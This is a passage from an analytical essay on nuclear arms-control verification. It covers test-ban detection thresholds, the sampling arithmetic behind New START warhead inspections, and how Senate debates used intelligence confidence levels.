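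Shelby also expected little from the international network. He thought it might add questionable data to a political dispute and make good American intelligence harder to use. According to the State Department, several governments said after the North Korean test that they were more confident in the assessment because they had the network's data as well as the American data. That is some evidence against Shelby's fear, although nobody had tried to hide that test.

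Shelby had a better case on inspections. Washington had wanted them to go ahead automatically, but China objected, and the treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve each one. The inspected country can also refuse American inspectors. Shelby worried that perishable evidence would vanish during the delay. Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, replied that most council members would be American allies or countries afraid of nuclear weapons. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, had counted the likely votes and thought it "pretty darned easy" to reach 30. He expected countries to vote in their own interest. Biden may well be right about a clear signal, but the council would find it harder to act on signals like those of September 1999.

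Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, announced that four former DCIs opposed the treaty. He named two, James Woolsey and John Deutch, who had both served under Clinton. James Schlesinger, a former DCI and defense secretary who opposed the treaty, was probably a third. Biden put into the record a list of supporters that included another former DCI, Stansfield Turner.

The former directors' opposition is weaker evidence about monitoring than it sounds. Deutch wrote with Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft that the programme for maintaining American weapons without tests was too immature to rely on. Schlesinger and five other former defense secretaries signed a letter that called declining confidence in American weapons the "dominant, inescapable result" of the treaty. Both arguments were about what the United States would lose by giving up its own tests, not about whether it could detect other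 countries' tests.

### Garwin's argument and its limits

Garwin conceded that countries could cheat on the treaty without the international network noticing, but he argued that they would gain little. Modern long-range weapons are thermonuclear, which means that a fission bomb, called the primary, sets off a second stage. Garwin cited a 1995 review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, which found that useful tests of this process exceed about ten kilotons. Explosions that large are easy to detect. In the hydronuclear range, he said, a tester would learn almost nothing, and even 100-ton tests would be of little value. Russian designers had shown interest in weapons of a few tons, but they could build those without testing, or test them undetected whether or not there was a treaty.

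The argument is convincing for a country trying to build its first thermonuclear weapon. It is weaker for tests between 100 tons and one or two kilotons by Russia, which already had such weapons. According to the same JASON summary, tests of up to 500 tons would show the United States whether a primary's "boost" gas, a small amount of fusion fuel that raises the yield, had begun to burn, a critical step towards full power. A 500-ton test in a good cavity might look like a seven-ton test.

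But JASON added that the tests would help to maintain weapons only if they continued for years, because weapon parts keep ageing and being replaced. A cheater would therefore have to escape detection repeatedly. If each test independently had a 20% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in five tests would be 67%. The Intelligence Committee had similarly said in 1990 that the cost and risk of evasion would rise with each illegal test.

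Few senators debated the treaty in these terms. Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported it, said in the Congressional Record on 8 October that verification did not catch some low-yield weapons and that the Senate had to balance the risks. He reported that Warner had told him the evidence could support a vote either way. Four days later, also in the Congressional Record, Bob Smith of New Hampshire presented the press report as an admission by the CIA that it could not verify key tests, and called the treaty "not verifiable". The CIA's reported doubt was about low-level tests, but Smith applied it to all tests. The Senate rejected the treaty the next day.

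### Thresholds after the vote

The published thresholds fell over the next 13 years, although they are not all measures of the same thing.

| Source | Kind of test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty negotiators, 1990s (informal target) | No attempt to hide it, anywhere except space | about 1 kiloton |
| Garwin, 1999 | Novaya Zemlya on one quiet day | about 1 ton, detection only |
| National Academy, 2002 | Hard rock in most of Europe, Asia and North Africa | 30–60 tons |
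| National Academy, 2002 | Hidden in a cavity | "cannot be reliably hidden" above 1–2 kilotons |
| National Academies, 2012 | Hidden in a cavity in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America | below 1 kiloton, for at most a 10% chance of detection |

Much of the improvement came from stations within about 2,000 kilometres of an event. They pick up high-frequency waves, which a cavity muffles less and which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Their distance from the test sites still matters. In 2007 the nearest station in the international network was 1,112 kilometres from Novaya Zemlya and 783 kilometres from the Chinese site at Lop Nor, while three stations were within 420 kilometres of the American site in Nevada.

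The 2012 figure, an improvement on the one from 2002, is the largest yield that a cheater could test with no more than a 10% risk of detection. It assumes that analysts have calibrated the stations and use data from nearby ones. A test over that limit might have only an 11% chance of being detected, so the figure does not mean that the network would probably catch a one-kiloton cavity test. Monitors who want a 90% chance of catching a hidden test need a separate threshold that is higher, possibly much higher.

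The intelligence agencies completed a new NIE on monitoring the treaty in 2010. It is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether its thresholds match those of the National Academies or how much it differs from the 1997 estimate. Neither of the Academies' studies claimed that the network could detect the smallest tests, so outsiders have difficulty checking later American claims that Russia and China tested at low yields.

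## New START: judging warhead numbers from a few inspections

In June 2010 the intelligence agencies also finished an estimate of how well they could monitor New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the cap covered the actual number of warheads on deployed long-range missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found in 1992 that American intelligence alone could not reliably monitor the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles.

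### What satellites could count

Satellite photographs show silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Under START, analysts could calculate a warhead total by multiplying the number of launchers they counted by the number of warheads credited to each type of missile. The total was precise, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START*, it might differ from the actual number by a third.

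Under New START, two missiles of the same type could carry different numbers of warheads, so analysts could no longer multiply the number of missiles by a fixed number of warheads for each type. Russia had to declare its warhead numbers, and American inspectors had to check them. Each side gave the other a database listing every long-range missile and heavy bomber, with its location and a unique code. It also included the total number of deployed warheads on each type of missile. The two sides updated the whole database every six months and reported most changes within five days.

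American inspectors could visit up to ten bases a year to check deployed weapons. After they named a base, Russia had an hour to stop moving missiles, or anything large enough to hold one, out of it. Russian officers then told them where each missile was and how many warheads it carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the officers had to show them how many warheads were on it.

Under START, each side had to show inspectors only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number credited to it. Even so, the two governments argued for years about the covers Russia put over its warheads during inspections, because some covers made the warheads hard to count. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that they had resolved many of these disputes, but not all. New START required each side to demonstrate a rigid cover before first using it and to let the other side measure it.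 Inspectors could also use radiation detectors on an object that the inspected side said was not a nuclear warhead.

### The sampling arithmetic

These figures are illustrative and do not come from the estimate. Suppose Russia has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. Inspectors pick ten missiles at random and count the warheads correctly. The chance that the first missile matches its declaration is 360 in 400. If it does, the chance for the second is 359 in 399, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about a 34% chance that all ten match, so the inspectors have about a 66% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. If only four missiles are overloaded, the chance of finding at least one is about 10%.

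For N missiles, of which K are overloaded, and n inspections:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − [(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

The table extends the example over several years. It assumes that the same missiles stay overloaded and that inspectors draw a new random sample each year.

| Overloaded missiles out of 400 | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
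| 4 | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 40 | 66% | 96% | over 99% |
| 80 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

A cheater is less likely to be caught if it concentrates the extra warheads on fewer missiles. To add 120 warheads, Russia could put one extra on each of 120 missiles, but ten inspections would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If it instead put five extra on each of 24 missiles, the chance would fall to 47%.

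Real inspections are also not a simple random sample. The ten visits cover bomber bases as well as missile bases, and if two of them go to bombers, the chance of catching the 40 overloaded missiles falls from 66% to 57%. Some missiles will be away from base on submarines or mobile launchers when inspectors arrive, and Russia could keep its extra warheads on those.

The Foreign Relations Committee thought this kind of evasion would be impractical for long. Submarines and mobile launchers need regular maintenance at base, and all crews, not just those with something to hide, need training away from base. Because each missile has its own code, analysts could also notice after a few visits that certain missiles were always absent.

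Finding an overloaded missile would not necessarily prove deliberate cheating either. If inspectors found six warheads on a missile declared to carry three, and Russia had declared no missile of that type with six, the committee considered intentional deceit a reasonable conclusion. If other missiles of the type did carry six, a single wrong declaration might be a mistake. Several such errors would be stronger evidence of deceit, but they take longer to find. In the example with 40 overloaded missiles, the chance of finding two or more is only about 26% in the first year and about 82% over three years.

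Most inspections would probably find nothing wrong. If analysts begin with a 20% probability that Russia has overloaded 40 missiles, the earlier formula for a clean record gives about 8% after one year without a mismatch and about 1% after three. A 20% probability that Russia has overloaded four missiles would still be about 16% after three clean years.

The committee reasoned similarly, without figures. It added that a clean result would be more reassuring if Russia declared the same number of warheads on every missile of a type, because this would suggest standard practice. It would be more reassuring still if that number was close to the missile's maximum, which would leave little room for extra warheads. The committee concluded that clean inspections might give confidence within a few years that there was no significant cheating, unless Russia became "desperate or profoundly foolish".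 The arithmetic supports this conclusion for large schemes, but for small ones it depends mainly on the belief that Russia had little reason to try.

### What became public about the estimate

Less is public about the 2010 estimate than about the one on START. In 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee published its own findings, which rated many of the monitoring tasks with a grade or a phrase. In 2010 the Foreign Relations Committee's report had a section for the Intelligence Committee's views, but it contained only a note on where senators could find two classified letters. One was from Dianne Feinstein, the Intelligence Committee's Democratic chair, and the other was from Christopher Bond, its Republican vice chairman.

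The Armed Services Committee also received a closed briefing on the estimate from Andrew Gibb, the national intelligence officer for weapons of mass destruction, on 14 July. Officials from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau attended its closed sessions on the treaty. No dissent among these agencies became public. Feinstein told the Senate that none of the senior officials at her own committee's hearing had questioned the estimate's judgments.

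The clearest public sign of the agencies' view is in the Foreign Relations Committee's report, whose drafters had read the estimate. They wrote that it would "still be difficult to determine with certainty" how many deployed warheads or non-deployed mobile missiles Russia had, and noted that Robert Gates, as DCI, had given the Senate the same two warnings about START in 1992. They also warned that monitoring New START would have to compete with other priorities for American intelligence systems, and judged the treaty "effectively verifiable" only if the government gave monitoring a high priority.

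The two leaders of the Armed Services Committee disagreed about how much the United States would learn about new Russian weapons. The chairman, Carl Levin, a Democrat, said that data exchanges and inspections would provide information comparable to what START had supplied. John McCain, the senior Republican, accepted that what Americans had learned under START would help for a while, but with fewer inspections and little telemetry, he expected them to understand future Russian weapons much less well. Even if McCain was right, analysts could still check whether Russia was keeping to the treaty, because New START's limits do not depend on a missile's capabilities.

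### Bond, the State Department and Feinstein

On 18 November 2010, Bond publicly told the Senate that he had initially been inclined to support the treaty but had changed his mind after reading the classified intelligence. He said there was "no doubt in my mind" that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 warheads.

His main public argument was that ten inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3% of the Russian force, which implies a force of roughly 330 to 500 missiles. The Federation of American Scientists replied that he had misunderstood the statistics, because the chance of catching a cheater depends on the number of inspections, not the fraction of the force inspected. It calculated that ten inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of exposing a cheater who had overloaded 10% of its missiles, and a 90% chance if it had overloaded 20%.

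The Federation was right about cheating on a fixed share of missiles. If 10% are overloaded, ten inspections have a 67% chance of finding one in a force of 100 missiles and a 65% chance in a force of 10,000. But if a fixed number are overloaded, such as 40, the chance falls from 66% in a force of 400 to about 10% in a force of 4,000. The Federation also chose 10% because it thought 10% more warheads would make no military difference, but this confuses the share of missiles with the share of warheads. With five extra warheads each, 40 missiles would carry 200 more, or 13% of the treaty limit. Even so, a 2 to 3% sample is much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than Bond's listeners might have supposed.

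Bond's other arguments were stronger. He said that one overloaded missile would not prove that Russia had exceeded 1,550 warheads, and that Moscow could always find an excuse for a wrong declaration. The Foreign Relations Committee, which supported the treaty, had made a similar point about single errors. Bond also observed that Russia had obstructed warhead inspections of some missiles under START, but the United States could still check the warhead limit using satellites and the counting rule. Under New START, obstruction would remove the main check on the limit. Years later, Russia did stop allowing inspections, and the United States could no longer check its declarations on the ground.

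The State Department published a rebuttal to Bond on 24 November. Gottemoeller (2010), its chief negotiator on the treaty, had already warned senators in testimony on 29 July not to confuse the department's assessment of whether the treaty was verifiable with the intelligence agencies' confidence that they could monitor it. She said verification drew on evidence from monitoring, along with legal interpretation, compliance analysis and information from other sources.

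Stansfield Turner had made the same distinction between monitoring and verification for SALT II in 1979. It meant that the State Department could judge New START verifiable even if the intelligence agencies had low confidence in their ability to count warheads. Bond blurred the distinction in his speech by using intelligence on monitoring to draw a conclusion about verification, but as a senator he had to reach such a conclusion before he voted.

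The department also judged, in the assessment Bond quoted, that Russian cheating would have "little if any effect" on the ability of the United States to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It added that even large-scale cheating would not affect American submarines and heavy bombers. Bond objected that a large Russian breakout from the limits would still raise tensions and cause serious instability.

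Feinstein argued the other side on 15 December, concluding that the agencies could monitor the treaty effectively. Besides the committee's hearing and written questions, she had consulted three Directors of National Intelligence, and committee staff had taken part in more than a dozen meetings and briefings.

| | Bond, 18 November | Feinstein, 15 December |
|---|---|---|
| Main judgment | The United States cannot reliably verify the 1,550 limit | The agencies can effectively monitor Russian activities under the treaty |
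| Inspections | Only 2–3% of the force in a year | 18 a year of all kinds, enough to meet monitoring objectives |
| Comparison | START, whose warhead limit satellites could largely check | No treaty, and no inspections since December 2009 |
| Sudden Russian build-up | Possible, perhaps without enough warning | Not a credible concern |
| What the treaty adds to monitoring | Something, but possibly little in important respects | Information the United States would otherwise lack |

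Much of the disagreement in this table comes from Bond and Feinstein judging different things. Bond judged the limit that was hardest to monitor, and he compared New START with the treaty it replaced. Feinstein judged the treaty as a whole and compared it with having no treaty. Bond conceded that, as a general proposition, monitoring would be better with New START than without it. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had made the same comparison "from an intelligence perspective only" and said, "We're better off with it."

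Bond and Feinstein disagreed most clearly about a sudden Russian build-up. Bond pointed out that Russia could legally deploy a missile with one warhead, test it with six and store the other five nearby. Feinstein replied that Russian forces had been shrinking for a decade and that Moscow would risk exposure if it secretly reversed course. The same intelligence could support both arguments, because Bond's was about Russia's capabilities and Feinstein's was mostly about its intentions.

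Feinstein also overstated what the new counting rule achieved. She said there would be "no more guessing" whether a Russian missile carried one warhead or eight. That was true only of the ten or so missiles that inspectors examined each year. For the rest, the agencies would have Russia's declaration and an inference from the sample. Neither she nor Bond said publicly how the agencies had graded the warhead limit in their estimate, or how many extra warheads they thought Russia could hide.

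In December another senator quoted Bond and agreed that the limit could not be "conclusively verified", according to the Congressional Record. This was a stricter standard than Bond's "reliably", and no sample could meet it. On 19 December Inhofe (2010), in *Amendment No. 4833*, argued that New START had "remarkably less verification" than START. The annual total of inspections had dropped from 28 to 18, but Feinstein had already argued that Russia had half as many sites to inspect as in 1991 and that the new inspections covered more. For counting warheads, the drop mattered less than it seemed, because START had also allowed only ten warhead inspections a year.

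### Would undetected cheating matter?

Gates, now defense secretary, wrote to the Foreign Relations Committee based on the new estimate. He said that he, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, judged that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout" under New START, because of the treaty's verification measures and the planned American forces.

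On the second reason, the letter said that American missile submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive an attack and could retaliate no matter how many warheads Russia had. Extra Russian warheads would make American land-based missiles only slightly more vulnerable. If Russia cheated for political advantage, the United States could put more submarines and bombers on alert and load more warheads on its own missiles.

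Chilton relied on this spare capacity too. He told the committee that he was comfortable because the treaty preserved a "hedge" against technical failure and a change in international relations. The United States planned to deploy its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry and to keep other warheads in storage. The committee thought Russia would have to produce more missiles and launchers to build a comparable reserve, and analysts would have a good chance of noticing that.

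The survival of submarines at sea does not depend on whether analysts have noticed the extra Russian warheads. But the United States would not load extra warheads in response to a violation it had not found, so Chilton's hedge protects most against cheating that the agencies discover or an open Russian build-up. Only the submarines, and any bombers already on alert, protect against undetected cheating.

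In 1992 the Chiefs would not say how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant. For New START they still gave no number, but they said Russia could not reach a militarily significant number. This made the test for verification much easier to pass. The committee used Paul Nitze's 1988 standard, that the United States should detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. If Russia could not commit a significant violation, a treaty could meet that standard even if the agencies counted warheads poorly. So the judgment that New START was "effectively verifiable" is little evidence of how well the agencies could count warheads.

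Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating mattered. Chilton's testimony suggests an answer. He said that without a treaty, the United States would have to guess the size and capabilities of Russian forces, and might then build too few weapons or waste money on too many. Declarations and inspections could improve those guesses even if they missed a few overloaded missiles. The committee did not assume the military's reassurance would always hold, because a Russian breakout might matter more as the two arsenals shrank. It recommended that the president consult the Senate immediately if he determined that Russia intended to exceed the limits.

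## How confidence levels became a yes or no in the Senate

The Foreign Relations Committee called New START "effectively verifiable", but Senator Bond, who had also studied the classified intelligence, said the United States could not reliably verify the treaty's main limit. A confidence level such as "low" cannot settle that disagreement, because it only describes how well analysts can observe something. To vote yes or no, a senator also needs a standard for how large a violation the United States must be able to detect, how confidently, and how soon.

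### Adequate, effective and foolproof

According to a background paper by the Congressional Research Service (1982), specialists in the SALT years avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute ability that nobody could attain. They asked instead whether verification was "adequate", and answered in five levels of confidence, from high to very low. The paper cites Harold Brown's testimony to the Foreign Relations Committee in July 1979.

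Three months after Brown testified, the Senate Intelligence Committee used four confidence levels, omitting "very low", and graded only how well analysts could monitor each limit. Brown had graded whether verification was good enough, which also required judging how much was enough. The committee could therefore have graded a provision "low" while Brown had high confidence that verification of it was adequate, if breaking it would have gained the Soviet Union very little.

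Under the SALT standard, a treaty was "adequately verifiable" if the United States had high confidence that it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. Reagan administration officials thought this standard was too weak. They believed the Soviet Union broke provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States was harmed politically if Moscow seemed free to do so. As the Congressional Research Service explains, their new standard of "effective" verification was meant to cover these smaller violations too.

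Paul Nitze defined effective verification to mean that if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would detect the violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" of it. The physicist Hafemeister quotes this definition from the INF hearings in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. It is almost the SALT standard under a new name. A White House fact sheet for the Moscow summit (Reagan Library, 1988) was broader and listed "timely detection of violations" as an aim without mentioning their size. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition for START and added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations".

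On the stricter view, a treaty is unacceptable if any violation might go undetected. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, describes a long-standing American demand for "foolproof" measures through on-site inspection. It gives the example of a total test ban under which only the Soviet Union secretly continues testing and improves its weapons. But that violation would be militarily significant, so Nitze's standard would also reject a treaty that let it go undetected. The two views differ only over violations that would give the cheater little advantage. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told senators in 1988 that no treaty could "fully guarantee compliance with its terms".

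### One weak provision under each standard

START's rules on air-launched cruise missiles are a good test because the agencies had low confidence in their ability to monitor them, and the Joint Staff had said publicly how much a violation would matter militarily. Russia might, for example, have loaded more of these missiles on a bomber than the treaty allowed. General Gary Curtin of the Joint Staff told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this kind of cheating generally carried little risk of a militarily significant violation, because bombers and cruise missiles are too slow to be much use in a surprise attack.

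| Standard | What the United States must be able to detect | Verdict on the cruise missile rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Adequate", SALT II | Militarily significant violations, in time to offset them | Acceptable, if Curtin was right |
| "Effective", Nitze | Militarily significant violations, in time to deny the benefit | Acceptable, if Curtin was right |
| "Effective", Baker | Those, and patterns of marginal violations | Doubtful |
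| Strict | Any violation | Unacceptable |

Baker's addition is the hardest to apply. Suppose analysts have a 10% chance each year of noticing a given overloaded bomber. If Russia overloads 20 bombers, and the chances are independent, analysts have an 88% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰) and a 61% chance of noticing two or more, which might begin to look like a pattern. If Russia overloads only five, the chance of noticing two or more is 8%. If one method of concealment hides all the bombers equally well, the chances are not independent, and the chance of noticing at least one could be close to 10%. Analysts may therefore have a good chance of finding a pattern even when the grade for a single violation is low, but only if the cheating is widespread and the concealment is not too well coordinated.

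Under the strict standard, the confidence level hardly matters. Even a provision rated "high" fails, because high confidence still leaves some chance of missing a violation. Someone who holds this view has no reason to read the estimate closely, except to find passages to quote.

### Military significance as a test

Intelligence agencies can supply only part of what Nitze's standard requires. Military planners have to judge how large a violation must be to matter, how long the other side would need to reach that size, and how quickly the United States could respond. If their answers change, the verdict can change too, even if satellite capabilities stay the same.

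For example, suppose Russia needs five years to build a hidden force large enough to matter, and the United States needs two years to respond. Analysts then have three years to find the force. If they have a 30% chance of finding it each year, they have a 66% chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.7³). If spare warheads let the United States respond in six months, the treaty becomes easier to verify, because analysts have four and a half years and their chance rises to about 80%.

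In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts thought the United States would not respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it lacked either the forces or the political will. On that view, no monitoring system could have met Nitze's standard, so better satellites would not have changed their minds. In 1979 the Senate Intelligence Committee also worried about political will, but it still thought SALT II's effect on monitoring was worth assessing separately.

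Whoever decides what counts as significant therefore strongly influences the verdict. The Joint Chiefs gave no numerical threshold for START, and for New START they said that Russia could not reach a significant level of cheating. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited US and Russian deployed warheads to 2,200 each, took this reasoning further. It had no verification provisions, and each side declared its own total. Defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty. He also said that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's, so it would have no reason to respond to a Russian violation by increasing its own forces. The Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote.

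The Senate once tried to get the test of military significance applied to past treaties. Its 1992 resolution on START required the president to list Soviet violations of earlier agreements along with acts of compliance, and to compare their military significance. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Foreign Relations Committee's majority at the time, reports that the executive branch's answer, in March 1993, had 11 pages on violations, a little over two on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. On the INF Treaty, the comparison ended with one sentence saying that the treaty's achievements had strengthened Western security. Officials had also dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the report's title. Hafemeister was judging the response to his own committee's requirement, and he wanted the report to give arms control more credit. But his complaint about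 the lack of a real comparison is fair, because administrations had relied on military significance to get treaties approved and this was a chance to show how they measured it.

### Did the wording track the vote?

The comparison below is rough because the public judgments on the five treaties came from different people, and for two treaties the agencies' own overall judgment never became public.

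| Treaty | Overall judgment made public | Weakest provision | Violation that could go unseen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | High or high-moderate confidence in most limits on numbers, under current Soviet practices | Some unnamed provisions, "low" | Not published | No vote |
| INF | No grades; Foreign Relations Committee thought fears of missing significant violations "probably" unfounded | Undeclared SS-20s | 50 to 550 missiles, depending on the agency, according to press reports | Approved 93–5 |
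| START | "confident that we can monitor most aspects of the Treaty well" | Non-deployed mobile missiles, "questionable" | Fewer than "several hundred" missiles | Approved 93–6 |
| Test ban | No agreed public judgment; Shelby called the 1997 estimate "not encouraging" | Very small or muffled tests | Up to 1–2 kilotons in a cavity, by a 2002 estimate | Rejected 48–51 |
| New START | No grades; Foreign Relations Committee judged it "effectively verifiable" if monitoring had high priority | Number of deployed warheads, and non-deployed mobile missiles | Not published | Approved 71–26 |

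START and New START are the closest to a fair comparison. In 2010 the Foreign Relations Committee repeated the two main warnings that Gates had given in 1992, and the military was reassuring both times. But 94% of the senators voting approved START, and only 73% approved New START. The counting rules, inspections and relations with Russia had changed, but it is hard to explain the difference in the votes by what senators read about monitoring.

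The size of the possible violation does not predict the votes either. The DIA's highest reported figure for hidden SS-20s, at three warheads each, comes to about 1,650 warheads, nearly as many as the 1,667 that the INF Treaty was expected to remove from front-line service. The Senate approved that treaty by 93 to 5. It rejected the test ban, although Garwin had testified that a cheater would learn little from tests too small to detect.

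The president's party fits the results better. Republican presidents submitted the INF Treaty and START, and Democrats submitted the other three. Five treaties and four votes are too few to prove much, and other explanations, such as the Soviet collapse before the START vote, overlap with this one.

The table probably understates how much monitoring judgments matter, because it includes only treaties that governments signed. Negotiators may leave out a limit they expect they cannot monitor, as they left underground explosions out of the test ban of the early 1960s. Senators' questions about monitoring also led to clearer inspection rights at Votkinsk before the INF vote. The estimates seem to have influenced what the treaties contained more than how senators voted.

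### How senators quoted the estimates

Supporters usually quoted the judgment on the treaty as a whole, as the Carter White House did in 1979. They quoted it accurately, but a cheater can choose which limit to break. Suppose a treaty has 20 limits, and the agencies would have a 90% chance of detecting a violation of any of 18 of them, but only a 20% chance for the other two. Averaged across the limits, the chance of detection is 83%, but a cheater who knows which limits are weak can break one of those and face a 20% chance.

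Opponents quoted the weakest provision, as Bond did with the warhead limit. This is a better guide to where cheating would happen, but it doesn't show how much the cheater would gain. A poorly monitored limit might allow 20 extra warheads, while adding 500 would mean breaking a limit that analysts can monitor well. START's two main weak spots differed in how much a cheater could gain. The Joint Staff could reasonably dismiss the weakness in the cruise missile rules, but the DCI and the committee both found the covert production of mobile missiles with their launchers "particularly worrisome". Opponents would have done better to concentrate on the mobile missiles.

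A third way to use an estimate is to cite the dissent, as Helms did with the DIA's figure for SS-20s. Senators are right to want dissents, but in public the dissenting number usually appeared without its reasoning, so listeners could not tell whether the agency had better evidence or a more pessimistic assumption.

Presidents can also take a side when agencies disagree. In 1987 an interagency committee split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, according to Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on testing that year. The CIA and the State and Energy departments thought it had not, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary's office thought it had. Reagan sided with the second group and charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. His successor, George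 H. W. Bush, withdrew the charge in 1990 after on-site measurements and a better allowance for geology. Hafemeister believes the 1987 process was politicised to relieve the pressure on Washington to accept Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. His department was on the side that proved right, so his account of motives needs some caution. The three-to-three count also gives policy offices the same weight as the analysts who measured the explosions.

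Others found it hardest to answer a senator who cited a secret document. When Helms sent his "Top Secret" paper across the hearing room in 1988, Shultz could not discuss it on television. Even the unclassified letter about it reached the public in different forms. The Los Angeles Times reported Sarbanes as saying that, in Webster's view, the alleged violations alone were not enough to draw conclusions about Soviet behaviour. In a fuller quotation in *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Webster's caution was about "the over-all monitorability of the treaty", a narrower point about the intelligence agencies' own job. Someone who knew only the first version might have thought that Webster was vouching for Soviet conduct.

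### The classified reports and the published pages

The Senate Intelligence Committee's classified report on the INF Treaty was 350 pages long, and the U.S. Senate published nine pages. The classified START report was more than 160 pages long, and the Senate published 14. Only about half of those 14 pages dealt with how well the agencies could monitor the treaty. The rest covered topics such as Russian inspectors spying in the United States and whether Ukraine could afford to destroy its missiles. The published findings on SALT II take up five pages. The committee produced no report on the test ban, and for New START the public got only a note on where senators could find two letters.

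The classified INF report, unlike the public one, included an assessment of how well the United States could monitor future missile treaties. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote a separate executive summary of the classified report. The committee devoted 48 of its 206 on-the-record meetings in 1987 and 1988 to the INF Treaty, but outsiders can see very little of this work.

In 1987 the committee's new leaders, with the support of the Senate's leaders, agreed that any member found to have leaked classified information would lose his seat on the committee, and that staff who did so would lose their jobs. Members also agreed not to take classified documents or notes on classified briefings out of the committee's rooms. These rules protected sources, but they also prevented the senators who had studied the estimate most carefully from supporting their public claims with what they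 had read.

A government can say which treaty limits are hard to monitor without revealing how it monitors them. In 1979 the committee would not name the provisions that it graded "low". In 1992 it named the weak provisions and published some of the grades, while saying little about how American intelligence worked. The main argument against naming them is that it tells a cheater where to cheat, which was a more serious worry with the Soviet Union in 1979 than with Russia in 1992. But a state that negotiated the limits and knows its own forces can probably guess many of the weak ones. The 1992 findings were much more useful to outsiders, who could compare each weak limit with what the military said a violation would be worth.

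Readers still had to trust that the 14-page version fairly represented the 160-page one. The committee's unanimous vote to issue the START findings gave some assurance, since members of both parties had access to the longer text. For New START, the chair and vice chairman read the same material and publicly drew opposite conclusions, so outsiders had no way to judge between them.

### How people read confidence statements

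The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) that "confidence" can mean how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, or how much the judgment might change with new information. In a survey experiment, the three had different effects on national security professionals' views of high-stakes decisions. The scenarios were hypothetical and the participants were not senators, but the distinction is useful for reading the treaty record.

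It helps most in deciding whether to wait. In 1988 the agencies' estimates of SS-20s ranged from about 700 to 1,200, so opinion was divided and the evidence was poor. But no agency seemed likely to find decisive evidence soon, so the delay Helms wanted would probably have achieved little. In October 1999 the agencies were already revising the test ban estimate and expected to finish within months. A senator undecided about monitoring had a much better reason to wait then, but the Senate voted anyway. A single grade of "low" or "moderate" would not have distinguished these two cases.

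Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner also tested whether numbers mislead decision-makers, as Kent's "poets" had feared. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), they found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information than those who received words. The implication for a treaty is less clear, because senators disagree about whether approving it or rejecting it is the risky action. The study also found that people who made their own estimates in numbers became more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters, so numbers might make some analysts' judgments worse even if they help senators.

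Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) argues that leaders are most likely to pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face serious opposition at home. The agencies' support is valuable then, partly because the public assumes that they know things others do not. A president seeking Senate approval for a signed treaty is often in this position.

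The treaty record contains only a few hints of such pressure. An unsourced newspaper report in 1988 said that Pentagon leaders had asked the DIA's director to lower his SS-20 figure and that he had refused. Hafemeister's account of the 1987 testing dispute describes the opposite pressure, to find a violation. Rovner's argument suggests that presidents would care most about the words that reach the public. A public statement such as Turner's assurance in August 1979 that cheating would bring Moscow no "substantial strategic advantage" may help a president much more than a changed grade that only a few senators will read.

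## How the monitoring judgments held up

Senators had to vote before anyone could know whether the estimates were right, and later events have tested only some of them. SALT II never took effect, so nobody can say whether its grades would have proved right. There is more public evidence on the INF Treaty, nuclear testing and New START, including a violation that the agencies caught early, missiles that became known late, and alarms that other governments still dispute.

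### The SS-20s and the SS-23s

The Soviet Union destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history by the US agency that ran the inspections. That was close to the 650 that newspapers had given as the Soviet declaration. If 654 was every SS-20 the Soviet Union had, the American estimates were wrong by these margins:

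| Estimate | SS-20s | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 8–16% too low |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | 700 | 7% too high |
| Draft NIE, majority view | 950 | 45% too high |
| DIA | 1,000–1,200 | 53–83% too high |

The count covers only missiles that Moscow declared, so it cannot show that 654 was the full total.

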